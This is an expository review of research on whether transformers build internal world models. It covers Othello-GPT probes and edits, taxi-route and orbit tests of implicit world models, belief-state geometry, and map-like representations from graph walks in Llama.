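In Othello the ceiling on accuracy is 1, because the moves determine the board. To find the floor, Garg trained classifiers on progressively richer summaries of the moves. Classifiers given only the square and the move number reach an accuracy of 0.62, and adding details about the latest moves raises it to 0.66. Adding who placed each disc, and how long ago, raises it to about 0.80. This last summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so the remaining gap of about 0.20 is due to flips.

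| Probe | Score | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

For the linear black/white probe, the share is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. Its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips, since a classifier without access to the model does better. The mine/yours probe recovers almost all the information that flipping adds. Garg's nonlinear probe was trained on less data than the original, so its share of 0.45 is an underestimate. The original probe's accuracy of about 0.98 would give a share of roughly 0.9.

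The answer depends on what the floor includes. A summary that approximated flips with a few rules of thumb would raise the floor and lower every share in the table. Garg also applied the method to probes for place names and true statements in language models, where some published claims held up much better than others.

### Where in the network the board matters

A model can represent the board in layers where that representation has no effect on its predictions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with one to eight layers. The one-layer models encoded much of the board linearly, and the smallest played legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing the board representation did not change their predictions to match. In the eight-layer model, edits failed in the last two layers, even though probes there were close to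 their most accurate. A model with four layers and one head per layer was large enough for edits to work.

These failures do not all mean that the model ignores the board. A one-layer model does hardly any computation after the point where the probe reads the board, so nothing could turn an edited board into new moves. Late edits to a deep model may come after it has worked out the moves. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found the same pattern in their own eight-layer model, where edits to a single layer worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onward. In their account, the early layers build the board from the move history and the later ones compute legal moves from it.

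From about move 30, this order sometimes reverses, and Nanda and colleagues found the complete set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Fewer squares are empty by then, and a larger share of them are legal, so a shortcut may be enough to predict the legal moves. Yet editing the board still worked in endgames, with only 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for the same task, and that the board circuit remains active alongside the shortcuts.

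### One board or many local rules

The probes and edits suggest a single internal board, but they do not explain how the model updates it. In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and colleagues studied individual neurons, the units inside the MLPs, and concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of their examples, a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied.

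The neuron only approximates the rule of Othello. Its activation depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not on the colour of the discs there, so it would make mistakes on its own. The model needs many such neurons, for different squares and directions, whose errors can cancel out.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict the neuron's activation. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. When they replaced these rule-like neurons with the trees' predictions, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

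They also tested whether a neuron does what its rule suggests. Removing a neuron whose rule concerns a diagonal that makes H3 legal should harm the prediction of H3 when that diagonal is present, but not when a row makes H3 legal. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, removing the matching neurons cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of relevant positions, compared with 0.8% of control positions. The difference supports the rules, but the probability usually didn't fall that far, so other neurons must contribute too.

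The two accounts are compatible on the main point. The decision trees take the board as input, and they work about as well when given the board decoded from the model. Local rules can therefore build an internal board and then determine legal moves from it.

A general procedure for flipping discs should work on any board, while a collection of local rules may fail on unusual ones. Edits to impossible boards succeed surprisingly often, which favours a fairly general mechanism. The endgame shortcuts count against one, as does the finding by Vafa and colleagues that a model trained on championship games may predict different moves for the same board reached by different openings. There is good evidence that Othello-GPT trained on random games represents the board, but these experiments do not establish the stronger claim that it has learned the rules as a general procedure.

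### Two games in one model

A model trained on two games might need two internal boards if the board were just a by-product of one set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on equal mixtures of standard Othello and one of three variants. In the first variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In the second, a move deletes the trapped discs, and players may place a disc next to any of their own. The third keeps the standard rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

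The models largely shared one board representation between games. Probes trained on standard Othello could edit the board in either rule variant nearly as well as probes trained on that variant. With scrambled names, the probe directions for the two games had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a single rotation per layer, the similarity was 0.98, whereas random directions reached only 0.68 after the same treatment. Chawla and colleagues then gave the model a standard game and rotated its activations partway through. The model then predicted the right moves under the scrambled names, except when the rotation was applied at the last layer.

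A shared board causes a problem when the same list of moves is legal in two games but leads to different positions. For standard Othello and the outermost-flip variant, Chawla and colleagues traced the solution to a small circuit. The MLP in layer 4 writes a signal about the squares on which the games disagree, and one attention head and the MLP in layer 5 pass it on. To test the circuit, they compared the probability on moves legal only in standard Othello with the probability on moves legal only in the variant. The standard Othello moves initially received 48% of the combined probability. Steering the circuit raised this share to 68% in one direction and lowered it to 1% in the other. Steering a different head in layer 5 had no effect.

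Removing the circuit showed that the model also uses it in normal runs. The total probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An average score would have hidden most of the circuit's function, because the two games usually have the same legal moves.

Long move lists from the deletion variant are almost never legal in standard Othello too. When a long list is legal in standard Othello, the model soon treats it as a standard game and mostly stops tracking the deletion board. Probes for the deletion board then read only about 67% of squares correctly, compared with 99% for the standard board. These results come from small models trained on pairs of games in equal proportions. A language model has to handle many more sets of rules, and its training data seldom separates them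 so neatly.

### When a readable board stops responding to edits

Brodjian and colleagues changed the rules to find out when a readable state is also editable. They trained the same transformer on four versions of Othello, using two placement rules, each with and without flipping. One is the standard rule, and the other allows a disc anywhere next to one of the player's own.

They scored readability from 0, for always guessing each square's most common state, to 1, for a perfect probe. For edits, they compared the new prediction with the correct moves before and after the edit, looking only at squares whose legality should change:

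*edit index = (distance to old moves − distance to new moves) / (sum of the two distances)*

A value of −1 means the prediction still matches the old board, and +1 means it matches the new one. The table includes two editing methods. One adjusts the activations along the directions of a linear probe. The other uses an inverse map, a small network that takes a board and produces a complete activation vector to replace the original.

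| Rules | Readable from moves | Readable from model | Probe edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard placement, flipping | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The board is harder to edit in versions where it is easier to read from the moves. In the last version, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a square's colour never varies between games. Probes score a perfect 1.00 even on an untrained network, so training cannot improve the score, and the model does not need to represent colour separately from the square.

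The results for the version with adjacent placement and no flipping are more puzzling, because the legal moves do depend on the colours. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map at only one point in the game, it edited single discs with an index of +0.86. It also worked at nearby moves by the same player, but not at moves by the other player. The model can therefore respond to a changed colour, although the general editing methods could not reliably produce that change. A failed edit may be due to the editing method as much as to the model.

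For contrast, Brodjian and colleagues built Rayworld, in which two discs move across a flat area at constant speed. At each time step, the model receives a single row of 128 pixels, like a one-dimensional camera image, and predicts the next row. Linear probes could read the discs' positions and speeds with a score of 0.87. But attempts to move a disc by editing along the probe's directions failed, with an edit index of −0.10, even when the probe's output showed that the disc had moved. Editing with the inverse map succeeded, with an index of +0.59.

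The inverse map seems to work by writing part of the next image directly. The model may never compute where the discs are in the two-dimensional world, because shifting recent images is enough to predict the next one. Brodjian and colleagues relate this to the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible predictions. Such a summary can leave out much of the simulator's state.

If so, a harder prediction task should produce a more editable state. The test of this used a version with eight pixels, where the model had to summarize the scene before learning which viewpoint to draw next. The summary therefore had to work for every viewpoint, and the index for linear probe edits rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the drawing step had access to the whole history. This is good evidence that training can change whether a state is editable, although the experiments cover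 only one architecture and test edits over a single step.

### How later moves shape the board

Predicting legal moves in standard Othello requires knowledge of the board, but a model does not need the whole board for a single prediction. Many discs can change colour without affecting which moves are legal next, so it is not obvious why a model trained to predict the next move should track them.

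Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that the activations at one move help predict the next move and, through attention, can also affect later predictions. In normal training, errors in those later predictions therefore shape the earlier activations too. When Rofin and colleagues blocked this influence while training an Othello model, probes recovered the board from its activations much less accurately. However, they trained only one model of each kind, and the blocked model also predicted moves less well, so the lower probe accuracy may partly reflect poorer learning in general.

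A comparison within the normally trained model avoids this problem. Rofin and colleagues called a disc useful if flipping it would change the set of legal next moves. Probes read useful discs more accurately than useless ones, and the gap tended to widen in deeper layers. By splitting up the training updates, they found that predicting the immediate next move helped the model represent useful discs but had no detectable effect on useless ones. The model's representation of useless discs came from later predictions and from using the same weights at every position. Its internal board is therefore more accurate for discs that affect the legal next moves, unlike a simulator's board, which is exact for every disc.

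### Detecting illegal moves

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examined what happens inside Othello-GPT when a game breaks the rules. An illegal move can land on an occupied square, land on an empty square without trapping any pieces, or be legal only for the other player. Linear probes on the activations could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish these violations from one another. The probes were worst at telling moves to occupied squares from legal ones, although most moves to occupied squares repeat an earlier move in the input.

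Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation vector z travels from one move to the next:

*step length at move t = ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖*

The detector compares the length of each step with the usual length at that point in 2,000 legal games. It then compares the four steps before the suspect move with the four steps starting at that move. After a violation, the steps tend to become shorter than usual.

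Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranks the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It does better on illegal moves that trap no discs (76%) than on moves to occupied squares (60%). Applying it to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, raises the overall figure to about 75%. Scores for legal and illegal moves still overlap heavily, and the detector can score a move only after three more have been played. The result is only a correlation, since Cao and colleagues did not test whether changing the step length affects the model's predictions.

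## World models judged by what they predict

In the Othello experiments, researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the model. Researchers can also test for a world model from outside, by checking whether a model's predictions are consistent with a single underlying map or board. These tests rely on the idea that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same futures. This idea is common to automata theory and computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction.

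### Same state, same futures

A taxi starts at intersection 1 of this small district and moves one block at a time to the north, south, east or west.

```
1 — 2 — 3 — 4
|   |   |   |
5 — 6 — 7 — 8
```

The routes E and SEN both end at 2, so the same continuations are legal after both. The route EE ends at 3. Comparing single next moves doesn't distinguish 2 from 3, because both allow E, W and S. Comparing two-move continuations does, because EE is legal from 2, but from 3 the second E leads off the map.

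In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode made this idea precise. Two histories s and t are equivalent if:

*for every continuation x, s followed by x is legal exactly when t followed by x is legal*

Their theorem implies that if histories fall into finitely many such groups, the smallest machine that recognizes the legal sequences has one state per group. For any two of its states, some continuation is therefore legal from one but not the other, though even the shortest such continuation may be long.

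In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the theorem into two tests for a trained model. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

The compression test compares two routes that lead to the same state, such as E and SEN. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. If the model rejects any of them, it fails on that pair.

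The distinction test compares routes that lead to different states, such as E, which leads to 2, and EE, which leads to 3. Some continuations, such as EE, SEE and ESE, are legal from 2 but not from 3, where only their last move is illegal. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first route but not after the second. Among the continuations that the model treats differently after the two routes, precision is the share that really are legal only after the first. A model that accepts everything passes every compression test but has zero recall on the distinction test.

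Earlier studies mostly checked whether a model's top prediction was a legal move. A model that accepted exactly the legal next moves after every possible history would have recovered the whole state machine, but near-perfect accuracy is much weaker evidence. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because only full columns are illegal.

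### Taxi routes through Manhattan

To try the tests on a real map, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and generated routes based on taxi rides. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as N or SW. One dataset has shortest paths, another has shortest paths found after randomly varying the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third has random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on each dataset, including one with 1.5 billion weights on 91 million random walks.

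Judged by their routes, the models do very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of origin and destination are valid, and the shortest-paths model finds the true shortest path 97% of the time. The new tests give a different picture:

| Training routes | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
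| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walks model scores 100% on compression when the continuations are one move long, and 50% on the full test. It almost always predicts the same legal next moves for two routes to the same intersection, and the disagreements appear in later moves. The full test is also strict, because with 30 continuations of, say, 50 moves each, the model has to pass 1,500 checks. If it passed each check independently with a probability of 99.95%, it would pass them all about 47% of the time. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that the model confuses half of all intersections.

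Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walks model's routes. Their algorithm adds a false street only when real streets can't account for a route. From 6,400 routes, it produced a tangle of streets that pass over one another or run east despite a "northwest" label. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are not just random.

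Detours show how much this matters in practice. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of moves with the legal move the model rated least likely, the share of valid routes from the shortest-paths model fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of moves replaced, it fell to 6%. The random-walks model was far more robust, and still produced valid routes 51% of the time with 75% of moves replaced.

The same contrast appears in Othello. The original Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. Championship moves may also reveal something about the players, so an ideal predictor might reasonably treat two openings differently even if they lead to the same board. But this would not explain illegal moves. When random legal moves were substituted 10% of the time, the championship model completed only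 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the random-games model. Random play visits many positions that good players avoid, which probably makes shortcuts less reliable during training.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tests chess models with an adversary that plays legal moves chosen to make the model's next prediction illegal. The test does not use a probability threshold.

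Vafa and colleagues also tested pretrained language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21. It often accepted a further clue after one set of clues but rejected it after another set that left the same seatings possible.

### An accurate map and an unreliable position

The map implied by a model's outputs can be incoherent even when the map inside the model is not. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walks taxi model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

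The researchers then edited the model's representation of the taxi's position by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the direction for another one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. With randomly chosen intersections, this happened in 8% of cases. The model also represented the streets. After the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and gave the model a move, the direction that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 77% of streets.

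Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to how the model stores this map. The directions for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, with 90% of their variation in 244 of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can make another intersection's signal stronger, and the model then favours moves that are legal there. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions.

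The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. These cases make up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the map reconstruction test, which uses much longer trips. The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues could decode the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 on which the model failed. Moving the destination farther away lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, but the position at the start of the continuation could still be decoded. The model therefore seems to lose its position during the continuation.

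If so, strengthening the correct position after every move should help, and it did raise compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under adversarial detours from 63% to 72%. The gain in compression closes only about a third of the gap, so either the repair was too crude or the model has other faults. The defence also applies only to the random-walks model. In the shortest-paths model, the same method reached 90% accuracy for only 13% of intersections, so the internal evidence is consistent with the poor test scores.

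Longer training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random-walks data for six passes instead of one. Their standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression, up from 0.50 in the original study, and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% random detours, up from 74%. They also trained a model to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next move, which raised the scores to 0.71 and 95%.

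A model trained to predict several moves ahead did equally well under detours but showed no gain in compression (0.64). *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports a gain from this kind of training, so the effect on compression remains unsettled.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

A coherent map of one city is still a modest achievement compared with a law that applies to new problems. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and much else:

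*F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²*

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would extrapolate in line with Newtonian mechanics. Their inductive-bias probe fine-tunes the model on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state, then examines how the model labels new inputs, without reading its activations. If the model generalizes based on that state, it should give the same label to inputs in the same state.

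A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that predictions explain) above 0.9999. But on the probe, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

Fine-tuning the transformer to predict gravitational forces also worked poorly. The researchers searched for formulas that matched its predictions and found a different wrong one for each of five samples, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not include distance. The search found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses and positions. The transformer does not necessarily use the wrong formulas, since a formula search can also return nonsense when predictions are merely inaccurate.

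In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times. The models had to predict the force at the other times without being told what the numbers meant. Most of their predictions were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to the predictions was Newton's. The test was limited to five solar systems and to models from 2025.

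Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame how the orbits were encoded. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the input didn't include which bins were close together. A linear readout recovered the coordinates from the trained token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and this imprecision makes distances hard to compute.

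Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the inputs during training, so that the model learned to correct small errors. What they could decode then depended on how many past positions the model received:

| Past positions | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately. The evidence comes from probes, so it does not establish that either model uses these variables. The task was also simpler than the original, because the sun's mass was always the same.

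In that simpler task, an ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the same future as the planet's position and velocity, so the same-futures criterion gives no reason to prefer Newton's description to Kepler's. The inductive-bias probe also requires that quantities such as force be easy to learn from the model's state.

Vafa and colleagues got mixed results with Othello. When they assigned random labels to boards, a transformer trained on the game was no better than one without that training at giving identical boards the same label (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). But when the task was to say which colour had more discs, the trained model was 96% accurate and the other 75%, so training on Othello had produced useful information about the board.

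The models also tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues take this to suggest that a model may track only enough of the board to predict the next move. But Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model showed the same kind of grouping and still represented an accurate position for nearly every intersection, so grouping by legal moves does not rule out a more detailed state.

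### Why prediction should produce states

Computational mechanics extends the Myhill–Nerode idea from which continuations are legal to how probable each one is. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all possible futures. If the process behind the data has hidden states, a good predictor can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far.

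Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is. After each token x, the observer updates the belief η, a row of three probabilities:

*new η = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))*

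Each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. The table shows the results for a few short histories.

| Tokens so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Probability that next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
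| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

For example, if the only token so far is a 1, it is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the process will probably emit the random bit next.

As with intersections 2 and 3, the difference between the histories "1 0" and "0 1" appears only two steps ahead. Both give the same prediction for the next token, but the token after that is certain to be 0 following "0 1" and has only a 25% chance of being 0 following "1 0".

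Distinguishing these histories helps a model make later predictions, as does tracking Othello discs that do not affect the next move. A recurrent network carries only its internal state forward, so the theory implies that this state must contain all the information relevant to the future for prediction to be optimal. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can use earlier tokens instead. Teoh and colleagues stress that next-token training alone does not guarantee that a transformer will form belief states.

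Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes with three to five hidden states and found that the networks represented beliefs about the current state. For one process, called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced that fractal. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, so the linear map could not have produced it from arbitrary data.

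Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its belief states give the same next-token probabilities, which makes it a better test of whether the model represents more than it needs to predict the next token. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The match appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers. They showed that belief states can be decoded from the activations, but they did not edit those states to test whether the model uses them.

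The layers can also contain intermediate results with a different shape. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers trained on Mess3 had one fractal after attention and another in the final layer. Only the final-layer fractal matched the theoretical beliefs. Attention builds the earlier one by adding up weighted contributions from previous tokens.

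### Grid walkers

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) separates a map from the predictions that depend on it. A walker takes 20 steps on a square grid. In one version it must return to its start, in another it must end at either of two points, and in a third it must return to its start while avoiding obstacles. Small transformers learn to predict the next step from at most the first eight steps.

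The best prediction depends on both place and time. For a walker that returns to its start without obstacles, the probability of a step is:

*P(step) = ¼ · (1 − Δu · u/τ) · (1 − Δv · v/τ)*

Here u = x + y and v = x − y are diagonal coordinates, the step changes them by Δu and Δv (each +1 or −1), and τ is the number of steps remaining. When the walker is four squares to the right of its start, it steps left with probability 0.44 if 12 steps remain and with certainty if four remain.

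Immediately after attention, the activations consist almost entirely of x/t, y/t and log t, where x and y give the walker's position and t is the number of steps taken. Together these explain 86% to 99% of the variation. They determine the position and the time, which are enough to predict the rest of the walk. They do not form an ordinary map, because position is divided by t. A walker two squares to the right after two steps has the same x/t and y/t as one four squares to the right after four steps, and only log t distinguishes them.

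This representation is almost the same for the first two versions, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and size. The MLP then turns it into each version's next-step probabilities, and the similarity between versions drops sharply. Because of the obstacles, three positions have the same next-step probabilities, but they remain distinct in the representation after attention.

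The attention head averages all past moves with about equal weight. Since a walker's position is the sum of its moves, a probe on the raw input could recover it too, so decoding the position is weak evidence of a learned map. The activations after attention retain almost nothing about the order of the moves, and this loss is more informative than the decoded position. Recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well, and probes could find the same quantities in them, but mixed with much other information. The task requires the information but does not determine how a network arranges it.

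### Reading a map-like picture

A picture of a grid or ring can therefore arise because nearby places have similar futures, or because the model has added up its inputs. It can also arise from how researchers average activations. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, demonstrated this with a hidden variable that moved around a ring of eight states. At each token, the state slightly steered a language model as it wrote ordinary-looking text, and a small transformer was then trained on that text.

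The trained model tracked the hidden variable. A probe on its activations identified the current state correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. The average activations for the eight states also formed a ring in the right order. But each switch moves to a neighbouring state on the ring, so averaging alone can produce a ring if the activations still contain traces of the previous state.

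Jerpelea excluded such traces by using only the text before the first switch, and the ring disappeared from the first two principal components. The first picture was therefore not good evidence for a ring, although the conclusion drawn from it was right. A direct search found a weaker ring in other directions. It explained 38% of the variation between the averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The ring order had no such advantage in a control model trained on text where the variable jumped between states at random.

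Under the Myhill–Nerode condition, different routes to the same place should lead to nearly the same point in the picture, at least if the remaining task is the same. Places with the same next moves but different later ones should stay apart. A picture that meets both requirements would be better evidence, and editing the activations can then test whether predictions depend on these positions. The grids that Park and colleagues found in Llama should be tested the same way, because they too come from averaging activations over a walk in which the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one.

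## Why graph walks produce map-like representations in language models

Researchers disagree about why a grid appears in Llama-3.1-8B's average activations after the model processes a long walk on a 4 × 4 grid of words. Park and colleagues concluded that the model infers the graph's structure and then uses it to predict the next word. Andy Arditi argues in an ICLR Blogposts article that the model instead copies earlier steps of the walk, and that the grid is a by-product of this copying.

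### Measuring the map

Park and colleagues also found rings and hexagonal grids in several Llama and Gemma models. On one ring, *apple* and *orange* were still close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the graph. Lepori and colleagues reproduced such maps in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, although for some combinations of model and graph the map formed early and then got worse.

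To measure how well the activations match a graph, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy:

*energy = sum of ‖h(i) − h(j)‖² over all edges between words i and j*

Here h(i) is the average activation for word i. Suppose a graph has two edges, one joining *apple* to *bird* and one joining *bird* to *sand*, and each activation is a single number. With *apple* at 0, *bird* at 1 and *sand* at 2, the energy is 1² + 1² = 2. If *bird* and *sand* swap values, the energy rises to 2² + 1² = 5. Low energy means that neighbours in the graph have activations that are close together.

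Energy also falls if all the activations shrink, and it reaches zero if they become identical, so a low value alone does not show that there is a map. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after rescaling the activations to a fixed spread and got similar but noisier results. Lepori and colleagues divided the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words. They also measured the correlation between distances in the activations and distances on the graph.

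### The case for an inferred graph

As the walk gets longer, the energy falls to a minimum, and shortly afterwards the model's accuracy starts to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first learns the graph and then predicts from it. They suggest that it implicitly searches for low-energy activations. They also prove that activations that minimize the energy without collapsing to a point would show the graph in their first two principal components. But the proof assumes that the energy is minimized, so it cannot show that the model minimizes it. The timing would also fit a process that produces the map as a side effect and accurate predictions a little later.

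Park and colleagues tried to rule out plain copying with a baseline. Their imaginary copier predicts perfectly as soon as the current word has appeared once before. If every word is equally likely at each step, its expected accuracy after l tokens on a graph of n words is:

*accuracy = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l*

On a 25-word grid, this gives 0.64 after 25 tokens and 0.98 after 100. A stricter version that requires two earlier appearances gives 0.26 and 0.91. Llama's accuracy rises slowly at first and then much faster, so it follows neither curve.

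This rules out a perfect copier, but real induction heads may need many repetitions before they outweigh what the model learned from ordinary text. Llama is also slower than the baseline. On the 16-word grid, the formula gives 0.98 after 64 tokens, while Llama takes around 1,000 tokens to reach 0.90. A model that had learned how the walk behaves could beat the copier, because stepping back to the previous word is always a valid move, even on the first visit to a word.

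### Removing attention heads

Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so an induction circuit makes a valid prediction whenever it repeats an earlier step. Arditi tested whether Llama depends on such circuits by setting the output of selected attention heads to zero.

| Heads removed | Accuracy after a long walk |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
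| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

The comparison with removing random heads shows that the damage does not come simply from removing many heads at once. Chance accuracy is about 0.19, because a word on this grid has on average three neighbours among the sixteen words. Accuracy still rises as the walk gets longer without the top induction heads, so something else in the network also learns from the prompt. It levels off when the top previous-token heads are removed instead.

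Removing 32 induction heads leaves the grid visible, but accuracy can drop to 0.40, so a visible grid is not enough for good predictions. The grid disappears when 32 previous-token heads are removed instead. This second result is less informative because induction heads depend on information from previous-token heads, so copying breaks down along with the grid.

### How neighbour mixing draws a map

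In a random walk, the information that a previous-token head copies forward always comes from a neighbour of the current word. An average over many occurrences of *apple* therefore contains *apple* plus a mixture of its neighbours. Arditi models this neighbour mixing with one vector e(i) for each word:

*mixed(i) = e(i) + average of e(j) over the neighbours j of i*

Sixteen random vectors show no structure in a PCA plot. After one round of mixing, they form a clear grid.

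A ring of six words shows why. Let the starting vectors have length 1 and be at right angles to one another, so that all pairs are equally far apart. Mixing gives:

```
mixed(1) = e(1) + ½ e(2) + ½ e(6)
mixed(2) = e(2) + ½ e(1) + ½ e(3)
mixed(3) = e(3) + ½ e(2) + ½ e(4)
mixed(4) = e(4) + ½ e(3) + ½ e(5)
```

and so on round the ring. Each mixed vector has a squared length of 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. The cosine similarity of two words is their dot product divided by 1.5:

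- **Distance one.** Words 1 and 2 share e(1) and e(2), so the dot product is ½ + ½ = 1 and the similarity is 0.67.
- **Distance two.** Words 1 and 3 share only e(2), so the dot product is ½ × ½ = ¼ and the similarity is 0.17.
- **Distance three.** Words 1 and 4 share nothing, so the similarity is 0.

Words are now more similar the closer they are on the ring. Although no step in this calculation is designed to find a ring, PCA places the words at the corners of a regular hexagon, in the right order, and the first two components contain 90% of the variance.

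The numerical measures cannot distinguish mixing from an inferred map either. In this example, one round of mixing halves the energy from 12 to 6. If we divide by the sum over all pairs, as Lepori and colleagues do, the energy still halves, from 0.4 to 0.2. Distances between the mixed vectors correlate at 0.94 with distances along the ring.

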